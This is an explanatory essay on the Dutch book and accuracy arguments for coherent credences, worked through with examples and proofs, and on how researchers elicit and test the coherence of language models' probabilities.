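# Betting and accuracy arguments for coherent belief, and which better predicts the beliefs of trained AI systems

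## Credences, coherence and what it means for an AI system to have them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is a little more likely than not might have credence 0.6 in rain. Probabilism, a central norm of Bayesian epistemology (the branch of philosophy that deals with degrees of belief), is the claim that rational credences obey the laws of probability. This claim needs a defence because people are psychologically capable of being 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain.

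Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the betting argument in the 1920s and 1930s. According to this argument, an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will regard as fair a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher James Joyce published the accuracy argument in 1998. According to his argument, for any set of credences that breaks these laws, some alternative set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

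Ramsey, de Finetti and Joyce wrote about people. Language models now also give probabilities for medical diagnoses, political events and stock returns, and researchers have begun to ask whether those probabilities are coherent.

### Worlds, axioms and coherence

In this setting, a possible world is a consistent assignment of true or false to each proposition under discussion, and it leaves everything else open. If the only proposition is that it will rain, there are two worlds, one in which it rains and one in which it doesn't.

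The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) states the axioms for credences as two conditions, which apply to a finite set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the "and" and "or" of any two. First, a contradiction gets credence 0 and a tautology gets credence 1. Second, if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, logically equivalent propositions get equal credence, and no proposition gets more credence than something it entails. A gambler who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number breaks the last of these rules.

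Few agents have credences in every proposition in such a complete set, so a more flexible definition is useful. A set of credences is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible worlds matches it. The distribution gives each world a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. It matches the credences if each credence equals the total weight of the worlds where its proposition is true.

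Joyce states the definition geometrically in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). If the propositions are put in a fixed order, their credences are the coordinates of a point. The possible points fill a unit square for two propositions, a unit cube for three, and so on. Each world is a corner, with coordinate 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. The coherent points are exactly the weighted averages of these corners, with the worlds' probabilities as the weights.

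A corner is a world only if its truth values can occur together. For the pair "rain" and "no rain", the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the other two corners make both propositions true or both false. The coherent credences are the points on the line segment between these worlds, where the coordinates sum to 1. For "six" and "even" on a die, the worlds are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their weighted averages fill the triangle where the first coordinate is no greater than the second, which is the rule the gambler broke.

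A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, because the point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line where the two credences sum to 1. The betting and accuracy arguments aim to explain why incoherence matters, which the picture alone does not do. Each argument needs some further vocabulary.

### Prices, scores and calibration

Suppose a contract pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. An agent's fair price for the contract is the price at or below which it would buy and at or above which it would sell. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, follow de Finetti in equating this price with the agent's credence in rain. If that credence is p, the expected gain from buying at price q is p − q, which is zero only when q = p. The fair price is therefore p, assuming that the agent values each unit of money equally and cares about nothing else in the bet.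 A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 1.2 for contracts on both and collect exactly 1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

The accuracy argument needs a measure of distance from the truth. A scoring rule provides one by assigning a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. The term comes from economics, and Joyce illustrates it with a meteorologist whose employer docks her pay according to how far her forecasts missed. Economists care about the incentives the penalty creates, but Joyce uses it as a third party's assessment of how good a set of beliefs is, whether or not the believer could have chosen others.

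The two scoring rules that matter most here are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, summed or averaged over propositions. If a forecaster has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and it rains, the summed score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. A dry day gives the same total. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored a slightly better 0.50 in both cases, which illustrates the accuracy argument's theorem. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.6 scores about 0.51, a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6, and a probability of 0 scores infinity. Developers use the log score to pretrain language models, applying it to the model's probability for each successive piece of text.

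Both rules are strictly proper, which means that every probability gives itself, and no other number, the best expected score. For the Brier score the calculation takes one line. If the probability of rain is p and the report is x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability x, and the squared term is smallest when x = p. Absolute error lacks this property. If p = 0.6, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.6 − 0.2x, which is smallest at x = 1, so a forecaster scored by absolute error would do best to report that rain is certain.

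The log score depends only on the credence given to what happened, so credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.9 in no rain would score better than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not it rains. The score works as intended only when the credences are constrained to sum to 1, or when it also penalizes credence in what did not happen. Language models meet the first condition for their next-word probabilities, as explained below.

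A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the propositions to which it gives credence 0.8 turn out true. Calibration is easy to confuse with coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, observe that a system which always reports its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, although its reports do not distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Such a system can also be incoherent. Suppose rain and snow never fall on the same day, and one or the other falls on three days in four. A forecaster gives credence 0.5 every day to "rain", to "snow" and to "rain or snow". Two of the three propositions are true on a wet day and none on a dry day, so in the long run half of them are true and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster is incoherent, because rain and snow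 never occur together and the credence in "rain or snow" should therefore equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.

Coherence does little to guarantee that credences are accurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster is wrong but coherent, so no Dutch book exists against them. Credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain in a desert are also coherent, but on a dry day their Brier score is about 1.96, nearly four times the incoherent forecaster's penalty. This is compatible with the accuracy argument, according to which some coherent credences improve on the incoherent ones in every world, but most do not.

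### What could count as a language model's credence

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, partly with human ratings, to answer questions. Any claim about the model's credences assumes a procedure for obtaining a probability from it, called an elicitation, and researchers use four kinds.

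The next-token probabilities themselves are the most direct candidate. The network's last step makes them sum to 1, which can look like free coherence. But they are probabilities of tokens, and credences concern propositions. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the gap with the question whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, since "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition as well, and even the total for all affirmations leaves out the probability that goes to irrelevant replies. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a ratio to deal with both problems:

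credence in p = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent),

computed after the question whether p is the case. A model that puts 0.45 on forms of "yes", 0.30 on forms of "no" and 0.25 on everything else has credence 0.6. Keeling and Street reject this formula because "probably" and "perhaps" also express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to count them. A prompt that demands yes or no makes that problem manageable. Their other objection is harder to avoid: "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can yield different probabilities. Different probabilities for one proposition under different wordings or formats are called cross-phrasing incoherence.

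Credences defined by this ratio can also repeat the rain forecaster's mistake. Hofweber and colleagues point out that their definition does not make the credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, because two different prompts produce them. A model could give 0.6 to assent after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.6 again after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", even though the token probabilities after each prompt sum to 1.

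The second candidate is the number the model states when asked how confident it is. It is available even when the developer keeps the token probabilities private. But the model draws its reply at random from those probabilities, so it may answer the same question with 70% on one occasion and 80% on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly reveal a credence.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's credence in an answer from how often the model gives it. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials, its credence is estimated at about 0.95. But the frequency depends on the temperature, a user-chosen setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. If two one-token answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds between them, so the first answer appears 69% of the time. Near temperature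 0 it appears almost always. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is the natural choice because it is the usual value in training, but they find no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies track belief. Matta and colleagues instead explicitly assume that the spread of sampled answers matches the model's uncertainty about the world.

The last candidate is the bets a model accepts, or more generally the decisions it makes. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses one point if it does not. An agent that maximises expected points accepts when its credence in the event exceeds 1/(r + 1), so odds of 2, 4, 9 and 19 test for credences above 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If the model bets this way, its credence lies between the highest threshold at which it accepts and the lowest at which it refuses. This measure is closest to what Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind,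 but it has the well-known weakness that a model may refuse a bet out of caution and not because its credence is low.

### Disagreement between the measures

These measures often disagree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and changed only the text before them. Average token-based confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Part of that difference probably reflects wording rather than belief, since a model may be unlikely to open with a terse answer unless the prompt asks for one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the confidence models stated as a number averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-based confidence on the same items, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that token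 probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence.

Stated probabilities agree more closely with decisions in more capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave several models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases drawn from kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models it could, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the act as a bet. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found closer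 agreement between stated beliefs and switch points in some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, than in others.

Even when a model's stated probabilities agree well with its decisions, they can omit information that the decisions reflect. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the model's information about the diagnosis, the decision should not help an observer who knows that probability to predict the true diagnosis. But adding the decision cut the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

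Incoherent answers can therefore mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the elicitation misreports them, which Matta and colleagues describe as a joint test. They suggest first checking whether the elicitation gives the same results for paraphrased questions, and attributing the incoherence to the beliefs only if it does. This check is useful but can mislead, because a method that returns a credence near 1 for every question also passes it.

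It can also be unclear whose beliefs are at issue, because a model's answers can differ between sessions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for probabilities. For a given case, typically about half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model had produced beforehand. One session might thus give rain a probability of 0.6 while another gives no rain 0.6, and each could be coherent by itself, like two forecasters who disagree. Filbry and colleagues therefore test related questions both in separate chats and within a single chat, which is a less demanding test of coherence.

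It is an open question whether the numbers obtained from a language model express beliefs. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pretrained model has none, because its internal states serve to predict text whether or not the text is true, but that fine-tuning for truthfulness can give those states truth as their aim. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses. The theorems behind both arguments still apply on this view, since they hold for any list of numbers attached to propositions. But a model can be called irrational only if it is an agent that acts on the numbers or uses them to aim at the truth.

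Two questions follow, and they could have different answers. The philosophical question is which argument, if either, gives a good reason why credences ought to be coherent. The empirical question is about training, which can penalise a system for inaccurate predictions or for choices that others exploit. Which of these pressures, if either, makes the probabilities of trained AI systems coherent?

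## The betting argument: incoherent beliefs accept a sure loss

Ramsey thought of a degree of belief as a basis for action. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), quoted in Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), he defines a person's degree of belief in p as the single fraction by which the person, when unsure whether p is true, multiplies any good or bad that depends on p. A bet can show what this fraction is, because someone who will pay up to 0.6 for a contract worth 1 if it rains is multiplying that 1 by 0.6.

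Ramsey also laid down conditions for consistent preferences, including that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. He argued that if a person meets all the conditions, their credences obey the laws of probability. A person who broke these laws, he said, would choose differently depending on how the options were described, which he called absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person, who "would then stand to lose in any event" (quoted in Hájek, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

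According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti in 1937 defined credences as coherent if no set of bets at prices matching those credences guarantees a loss.

Hájek reconstructs the argument in four steps. First, an agent's credences match its betting prices. Second, if the prices break the laws of probability, a Dutch book exists at those prices. Third, the agent is therefore open to a sure loss. Fourth, an agent open to a sure loss is irrational. The second step is a theorem, and the objections all concern the other three.

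A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain pays 1.2 for two contracts, one on each outcome, that together return 1, and so loses 0.2 whatever the weather. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, the forecaster loses 0.2 by selling both contracts for 0.8 and then owing 1.

The gambler who is more confident of a six than of an even number makes a less obvious mistake. Suppose the gambler's credence is 0.3 for a six and 0.2 for an even number. The bettor sells the gambler a contract on "six" for 0.3 and buys one on "even" for 0.2, which leaves the gambler 0.1 down before the roll. If the die lands on six, both contracts pay and the payments cancel. If it lands on an odd number, neither pays. If it lands on two or four, the gambler loses a further 1.

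The bettor needs no inside information to make a Dutch book against an incoherent agent, because the bets lose the agent money in every possible world. Someone who knew tomorrow's weather could also win money from a coherent forecaster, but the same bets would have lost if the weather had been different. Hájek points out that an agent open to a Dutch book could discover the sure loss by reasoning alone. He takes the argument to concern a fault internal to the credences, and it would hold even if the bettor found the right bets by luck.

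### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

Suppose an agent has credences c₁, …, cₙ in a finite list of propositions. A bettor chooses a stake sᵢ for each one. If sᵢ is positive, the agent buys sᵢ contracts on that proposition at price cᵢ each, and if it is negative the agent sells them. In a world w, where wᵢ is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, the agent's total gain is

s · (w − c) = s₁(w₁ − c₁) + … + sₙ(wₙ − cₙ).

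By the Dutch book theorem, if the credences are incoherent, some choice of stakes makes this sum negative in every world. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955, that no choice of stakes does this if the credences are coherent.

Both theorems have a short geometrical proof. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the worlds, so the straight line between any two coherent points contains only coherent points. If c is incoherent, it lies outside the coherent region, and one coherent point v is closest to it. The line through v at right angles to the line from v to c separates c from the coherent region (with more than two propositions, this separating line is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). If any coherent point lay on c's side, a short enough step from v towards that point would stay within the region and end closer to c than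 v is, but v is the closest coherent point.

The stakes of the Dutch book come from the direction of the first line. Let s = c − v. Since every world lies on the second line or on its far side from c, s · (w − v) is zero or less for every w. Therefore

s · (w − c) = s · (w − v) − s · (c − v) ≤ −|c − v|²,

and the agent loses at least the squared distance between c and v in every world. For the forecaster at (0.6, 0.6), the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5). The stakes are 0.1 on each proposition and the loss is 0.02, so stakes ten times as large give the loss of 0.2. For the gambler at (0.3, 0.2), the nearest coherent point is (0.25, 0.25). The stakes are 0.05 and −0.05, which means buying "six" and selling "even", as before.

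Conversely, an agent with coherent beliefs never accepts a sure loss. If c is coherent, it is an average of the worlds with weights p(w) that sum to 1. Averaging the agent's gain with the same weights gives s · (c − c) = 0. An average of negative numbers cannot be zero, so the agent at least breaks even in some world.

Together, the two theorems show that the same credences count as coherent under de Finetti's definition and under the definition by probability distributions. The betting argument needs both theorems because, as Hájek observes, without the converse everyone might be open to sure losses, in which case obeying the laws of probability would protect no one. He compares this to a rule whose violators all eventually die, which gives them no reason to obey it if those who obey it die too.

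The theorems also depend on what counts as a possible world. A bet that water is not H₂O could never have won, yet a person who knew no chemistry had good reason to be unsure. Hájek concludes that some guaranteed losses involve no irrationality. The relevant losses here are those that occur under every consistent assignment of truth values, for finitely many bets placed at one time. Bets spread over time and infinite sets of bets require separate arguments.

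### Money pumps

Ramsey's condition on preferences also has a betting-style defence. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste that three lumps are sweeter than one, and prefers the sweeter cup. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

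In the standard money pump, the drinker starts with A. An exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus a small payment. The drinker accepts each trade and ends up with the original cup and less money, an outcome labeled A−. The payment has to be small enough for the drinker to prefer A− to B, and Gustafsson argues that some such payment must exist if the drinker prefers A to B.

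A drinker who knows the whole plan can avoid the loss. They would take A− over B at the third offer, so accepting the second offer leads to A−, while refusing it leaves them with C, which they prefer to A−. They therefore take the first trade, refuse the second and keep C without paying anything. Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard pump, because being exploited by someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational.

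The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* works despite such foresight, because it asks for the payment first. The drinker again starts with A.

1. The exploiter offers to exchange A for A−. If the drinker accepts, the trading ends.
2. If not, the exploiter offers to exchange A for B, and acceptance again ends the trading.
3. If the drinker refuses that too, the exploiter offers to exchange A for C.

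At the third offer, the drinker would choose C over A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the drinker would choose B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, so the drinker chooses A− and pays. The drinker could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight assumed that the drinker would still trust their own future rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that this is implausible and instead use decision problems in which the recommended move always ends the trading. The Upfront Money Pump is one of these, but it still assumes that the drinker judges each offer only by what can happen from then on. A drinker who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and kept to that plan, would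 avoid the loss, although Gustafsson argues against this way out.

Gustafsson classes Dutch books as money-pump arguments about credences, but the two work differently. The coffee drinker prefers each trade and is certain what it will bring, so there is no credence to criticise. In a Dutch book, the agent considers each bet merely fair and can take them all at once, but together they guarantee a loss. The money pump therefore relies on an assumption about how agents choose in a sequence, while the Dutch book's weakest point is its assumption about how the values of bets combine.

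### Sure gains and refused bets

Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the loss into a gain. The forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could sell both contracts instead of buying them, collecting 1.2 and paying out 1. Hájek's objection, known as the Czech book argument, uses this symmetry. Incoherent agents, and only they, can be offered bets they consider fair that together guarantee them a gain. If the guaranteed loss is a reason to be coherent, the guaranteed gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

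The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hájek's own repair, which is to consider bets that are fair or favourable, since a sensible agent accepts both. Coherent agents can then also make sure gains. A forecaster with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would sell each contract at 0.6 and make the same 0.2 as the incoherent forecaster. But only incoherent agents would accept a sure loss. By a coherent agent's own probabilities, every fair or favourable bet has an expected gain of zero or more, and so does any set of them, whereas a set that lost money in every world would have a negative expected gain. This answers the mirror-image objection, but it does not make the losing bets any more likely to be offered than the winning ones.

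An incoherent agent can also decline to bet. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book with the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that danger, but its mere possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. The strength of the reason depends on how probable the danger is, and most people rightly think that no bettors nearby are waiting to exploit their incoherence. Even if there are, the forecaster may notice that the two contracts together cost 1.2 and can pay only 1.

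One response is to remove the option of refusing to bet. Hájek describes a game, based on a proposal of de Finetti's, in which the agent must announce a price for each of several possibilities. An opponent, the Dutchman, then chooses the stakes and direction of each bet, and the agent receives the most favourable result the bets allow. The agent can never be sure of coming out ahead, because the Dutchman can set every stake to zero. The agent is certain to lose exactly when the prices are incoherent, so anyone who has to play this game should announce coherent prices. Few people have to play it, but a training process that penalised exploitable choices might put an AI system in a similar position.

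Compulsory betting can also make an agent's prices differ from its credences. Suppose an agent must price a contract on a mathematical statement without knowing whether the statement is a theorem or a contradiction. A credence of 0.5 may best reflect the evidence. But a price of 0.5 guarantees a loss to an opponent who picks the right side, whereas a price of 0 or 1 has a chance of being correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such cases to argue that prudent prices can differ from reasonable credences even in the situations that suit the betting argument best.

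A better reply to the agent who refuses is that refusing does not remove the problem. A forecaster who turns down both contracts for a total of 1.2 avoids the loss by recognising that the pair is worth 1, but still values each contract at 0.6. These valuations conflict if a pair of contracts should be worth the sum of its parts.

### Packages of bets

The "package principle" is the assumption that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. It does not always hold. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) describes someone who has $2, needs $1 for the bus, and would rather take a $6 taxi. Risking $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six is attractive, because the other dollar still pays for the bus. The same is true of a bet on five. But taking both bets would risk having to walk home, so the person reasonably refuses the pair.

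Placing one bet can change the chance of winning another, even when the stakes are trivial. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less likely to win a bet on her mood. Ignoring such cases would leave a gap in the betting argument, because an agent's only incoherent credences might be about propositions like these, and those credences would still be irrational according to probabilism.

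Armendt shows exactly where the principle enters. Let p and q be propositions that cannot both be true, and let V be the value of a bet. The argument needs

V(bet on p) + V(bet on q) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "p or q").

The second equality, that the pair of bets is worth the same as the single bet, is hard to deny. If p and q can't both be true, a bet that pays 1 on p and a bet that pays 1 on q together pay the same in every world as a single bet that pays 1 on "p or q", so anyone who values the pair and the single bet differently is giving the same payoffs two different values. But consistency alone does not require the first equality, the package principle, which says that the pair is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately. An agent could give "p or q" a credence that differs from the sum of its credences in p and q, value the pair and the single bet identically, and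 so refuse the Dutch book without contradiction.

Defenders usually respond by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much the agent values each outcome. Losing the bus fare then counts for as much as it matters to the agent. But the standard way to define utility comes from Ramsey's other result, that consistent preferences determine both utilities and coherent credences. Hájek notes that this result is already an argument for probabilism, so the Dutch book adds little.

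Armendt tries to defend the argument with a rougher notion of value. The most natural reason to value a pair of bets at less than the sum of their separate values is a special aversion to compounded losses. But someone with that aversion should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, and so should never have accepted that one betting price can represent a belief at every stake. Armendt thinks that someone who objects to doubling the stake is rejecting the whole idea of degrees of belief that guide action, not exposing a fallacy in the argument. His reply covers only pairs worth less than the sum. He concedes that the existing assumptions don't rule out pairs worth more, though he finds few plausible examples.

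When someone with plenty of money makes small bets, interference is usually negligible, and valuing the two rain contracts at 1.2 still looks like a mistake. This is good evidence for the package principle in ordinary cases, but it doesn't prove probabilism's claim that every violation of the addition rule is irrational.

### The sure loss as a symptom

The objections so far treat the loss of money as the problem. Christensen points out that such a loss could show at most that incoherence is imprudent, whereas probabilists want to show that the beliefs themselves are defective. Incoherence would also be imprudent if a Bayesian thought police tortured everyone whose credences broke the laws of probability, but the torture would not reveal any defect in their beliefs.

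Brian Skyrms and Armendt, following Ramsey's remark about absurd choices, treat the Dutch book as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency in the agent's beliefs. In Armendt's account, the bettor sells the agent something at a high price and buys it back at a low one. This is possible only because the agent already values the same option in two different ways at once, a flaw Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. On this reading, the agent has the flaw even if no bettor exists or the agent would refuse the bets.

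The description fits violations of the addition rule best, and even there it assumes the package principle. Other violations may involve only one valuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is not fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they have not heard that it has been proved. Armendt could answer that a contract paying 1 if a logical truth holds amounts to a gift of 1, so a person who values it at 0.9 still gives one thing two values. But the person does not know that the contract and the gift are the same thing. Hájek asks whether such a failure is really inconsistency or only a lack of logical omniscience. The distinction may not matter for an ideal reasoner, since either would be a defect.

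Christensen goes further and separates credences from preferences. A low credence in getting a job can explain a friend's sadness, and a rising credence that there is a stranger in the house can explain fear, even when no one is choosing between options. He also finds it conceivable that a being could have degrees of belief but no preferences. If so, credences cannot simply be dispositions to bet. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), he proposed that credences "sanction as fair" the corresponding bets, meaning that they justify regarding those bets as fair, other things being equal. On this view, credences are defective if they justify regarding as fair a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

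Patrick Maher made two criticisms of this argument. The first concerns the phrase "other things being equal". A set of bets may turn out badly because other things were not equal, as with the bus fare, and not because the beliefs were at fault. Christensen accepted the point and restricted the argument to what he calls a simple agent, who values only money and values each dollar equally. A simple agent with credence 2/3 in p should regard as fair a bet that wins $1 if p is true and loses $2 if it is false. When a simple agent's credences justify bets that together guarantee a loss, Christensen concludes that the credences are at fault. He then extends the conclusion to everyone, arguing that the agent's simple values only made the fault easier to see.

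Maher's second criticism is that the argument is circular. A simple agent with credences of 1/3 in p and 1/3 in not-p would sell both contracts for a total of 2/3 and owe 1. But a critic of the addition rule can insist that each belief is fine and that nothing follows about the two bets together. Answering that the credences ought to sum to 1 would beg the question. Christensen replies that people with no opinion about the addition rule could still accept that the odds justified by different beliefs should fit together when neither bet affects the value of the other.

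This reply is partly convincing. The bus fare and the fear of compounded losses don't apply to a simple agent, so the critic needs another reason to value the pair differently from its parts. Hájek's election case could provide one, because an agent who cares only about money can still think that placing one bet affects the outcome of another. If we exclude that possibility too, the critic's position is hard to justify, though not contradictory.

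The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further doubt about extending the argument from simple agents to everyone else. Beliefs justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the defect in the simple agent might belong to the combination. Christensen answers that the preferences only reveal the defect, which could also exist in a being that evaluates nothing. The Dutch book gives no independent way to check this, since a being without preferences has no reason to regard any bet as fair or unfair. If its credences are defective, it should be possible to explain the defect by their relation to the truth.

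## The accuracy argument: incoherent beliefs are needlessly far from the truth

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued that credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are defective even if the forecaster never bets and doesn't care about money, because they are further from the truth than they need to be. He agreed with Skyrms that a Dutch book exposes inconsistent valuations, but pointed out that this inconsistency is in the agent's preferences. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara had objected in 1979 that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. Joyce thought only an argument about the accuracy of credences could meet this objection.

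### Credences as estimates

An all-or-nothing belief is either right or wrong, but credences need a graded standard of accuracy. Joyce explains this with Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guessing and estimating. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats is wrong if the player gets three. But an estimate of two is then better than an estimate of nine, and 3.27 can be a sensible estimate even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.6 in rain is off by 0.4 if it rains and by 0.6 if it doesn't.

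Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony had earlier tried to defend probabilism using calibration as the standard of accuracy. Joyce rejects that standard with an example of four propositions, only the first two of which are true. Credences of 0.5 in all four are perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0 are slightly miscalibrated, even though each is closer to the truth. A measure of accuracy should therefore depend on how far each credence is from the truth value of its proposition.

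### Why some coherent alternative is always closer

The Brier score does this. It is the squared straight-line distance between the point representing the credences and the corner representing the actual world. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the forecaster's penalty from 0.52 to 0.50 in both worlds. Any coherent credences that give rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 also lower the penalty in both worlds. Outside that range, a coherent alternative does better in one world and worse in the other.

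De Finetti proved the general result for a game in which the player pays the score as a money penalty. Let c be any incoherent point and v the closest coherent point to it. For every world w,

|w − c|² = |w − v|² + |v − c|² + 2(w − v) · (v − c).

The last term is never negative, because no world lies on c's side of the separating line used to prove the Dutch book theorem. Therefore

|w − c|² ≥ |w − v|² + |v − c|²,

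so v has a lower penalty than c in every world, by at least the squared distance between them. For the forecaster that is 0.02. The gambler with credence 0.3 in a six and 0.2 in an even number does better with 0.25 in each. The change saves 0.005 if the die lands on six or on an odd number, and 0.105 if it lands on two or four.

Coherent credences have no such alternative. If c is coherent, it is a weighted average of the worlds, with weights p(w). Under those weights, the average penalty of any other point d is the average penalty of c plus |d − c|². Since d does worse on average, it must do worse in at least one world.

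The argument depends on this second half as much as the betting argument depends on the converse Dutch book theorem. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, illustrates why with a choice called Name Your Fortune, in which you receive whatever sum of money you name. Every option is worse than some other, because you could always have named a larger sum, but it would be odd to call every option irrational.

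### Which measure of inaccuracy?

The proof relies on squared distance. De Finetti could choose this penalty freely, since a player who wants money will try to minimise any money penalty. But Joyce had to justify the choice of measure, because a believer who cares about truth has reason to minimise a penalty only if it measures distance from the truth. He therefore proposed six conditions that any reasonable measure should meet.

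Four of them are fairly modest. Inaccuracy should change continuously with the credences and grow without limit as a credence moves away from its truth value. It should depend only on credences and truth values. Moving one credence closer to its truth value should reduce inaccuracy if the others stay the same. The same set of distances between credences and truth values should count equally in every world.

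The other two conditions concern compromises between two equally inaccurate sets of credences. The halfway compromise must be more accurate than either set, and two compromises on opposite sides of the halfway point must be equally accurate if they are equally far from it. Joyce proved that under any measure that meets all six conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every world.

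In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher rejected both conditions on compromises. Joyce had defended the halfway condition by saying that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue," meaning that if a change in credences does not improve accuracy, going twice as far in the same direction should not either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Maher replied that this reason rules out a halfway point that is worse than both ends, but not one that is exactly as bad as they are.

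The absolute-value score, which adds up the distances between credences and truth values, allows such ties. Under this score the accuracy argument fails even for the forecaster. With credence x in rain and y in no rain, the penalty is 1 − x + y if it rains and 1 + x − y if it doesn't. The two penalties always sum to 2, so no change to the credences can lower both. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 1 whether or not it rains, the same as 0.5 and 0.5.

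With more than two possibilities, the absolute-value score can favour incoherence. Joyce gave the example of a fair die in 2009. Credences of 1/6 in each face have a total penalty of 10/6, with 5/6 for the face that comes up and 1/6 for each of the others. Incoherent credences of 0 in every face have a total penalty of 1, whichever face comes up.

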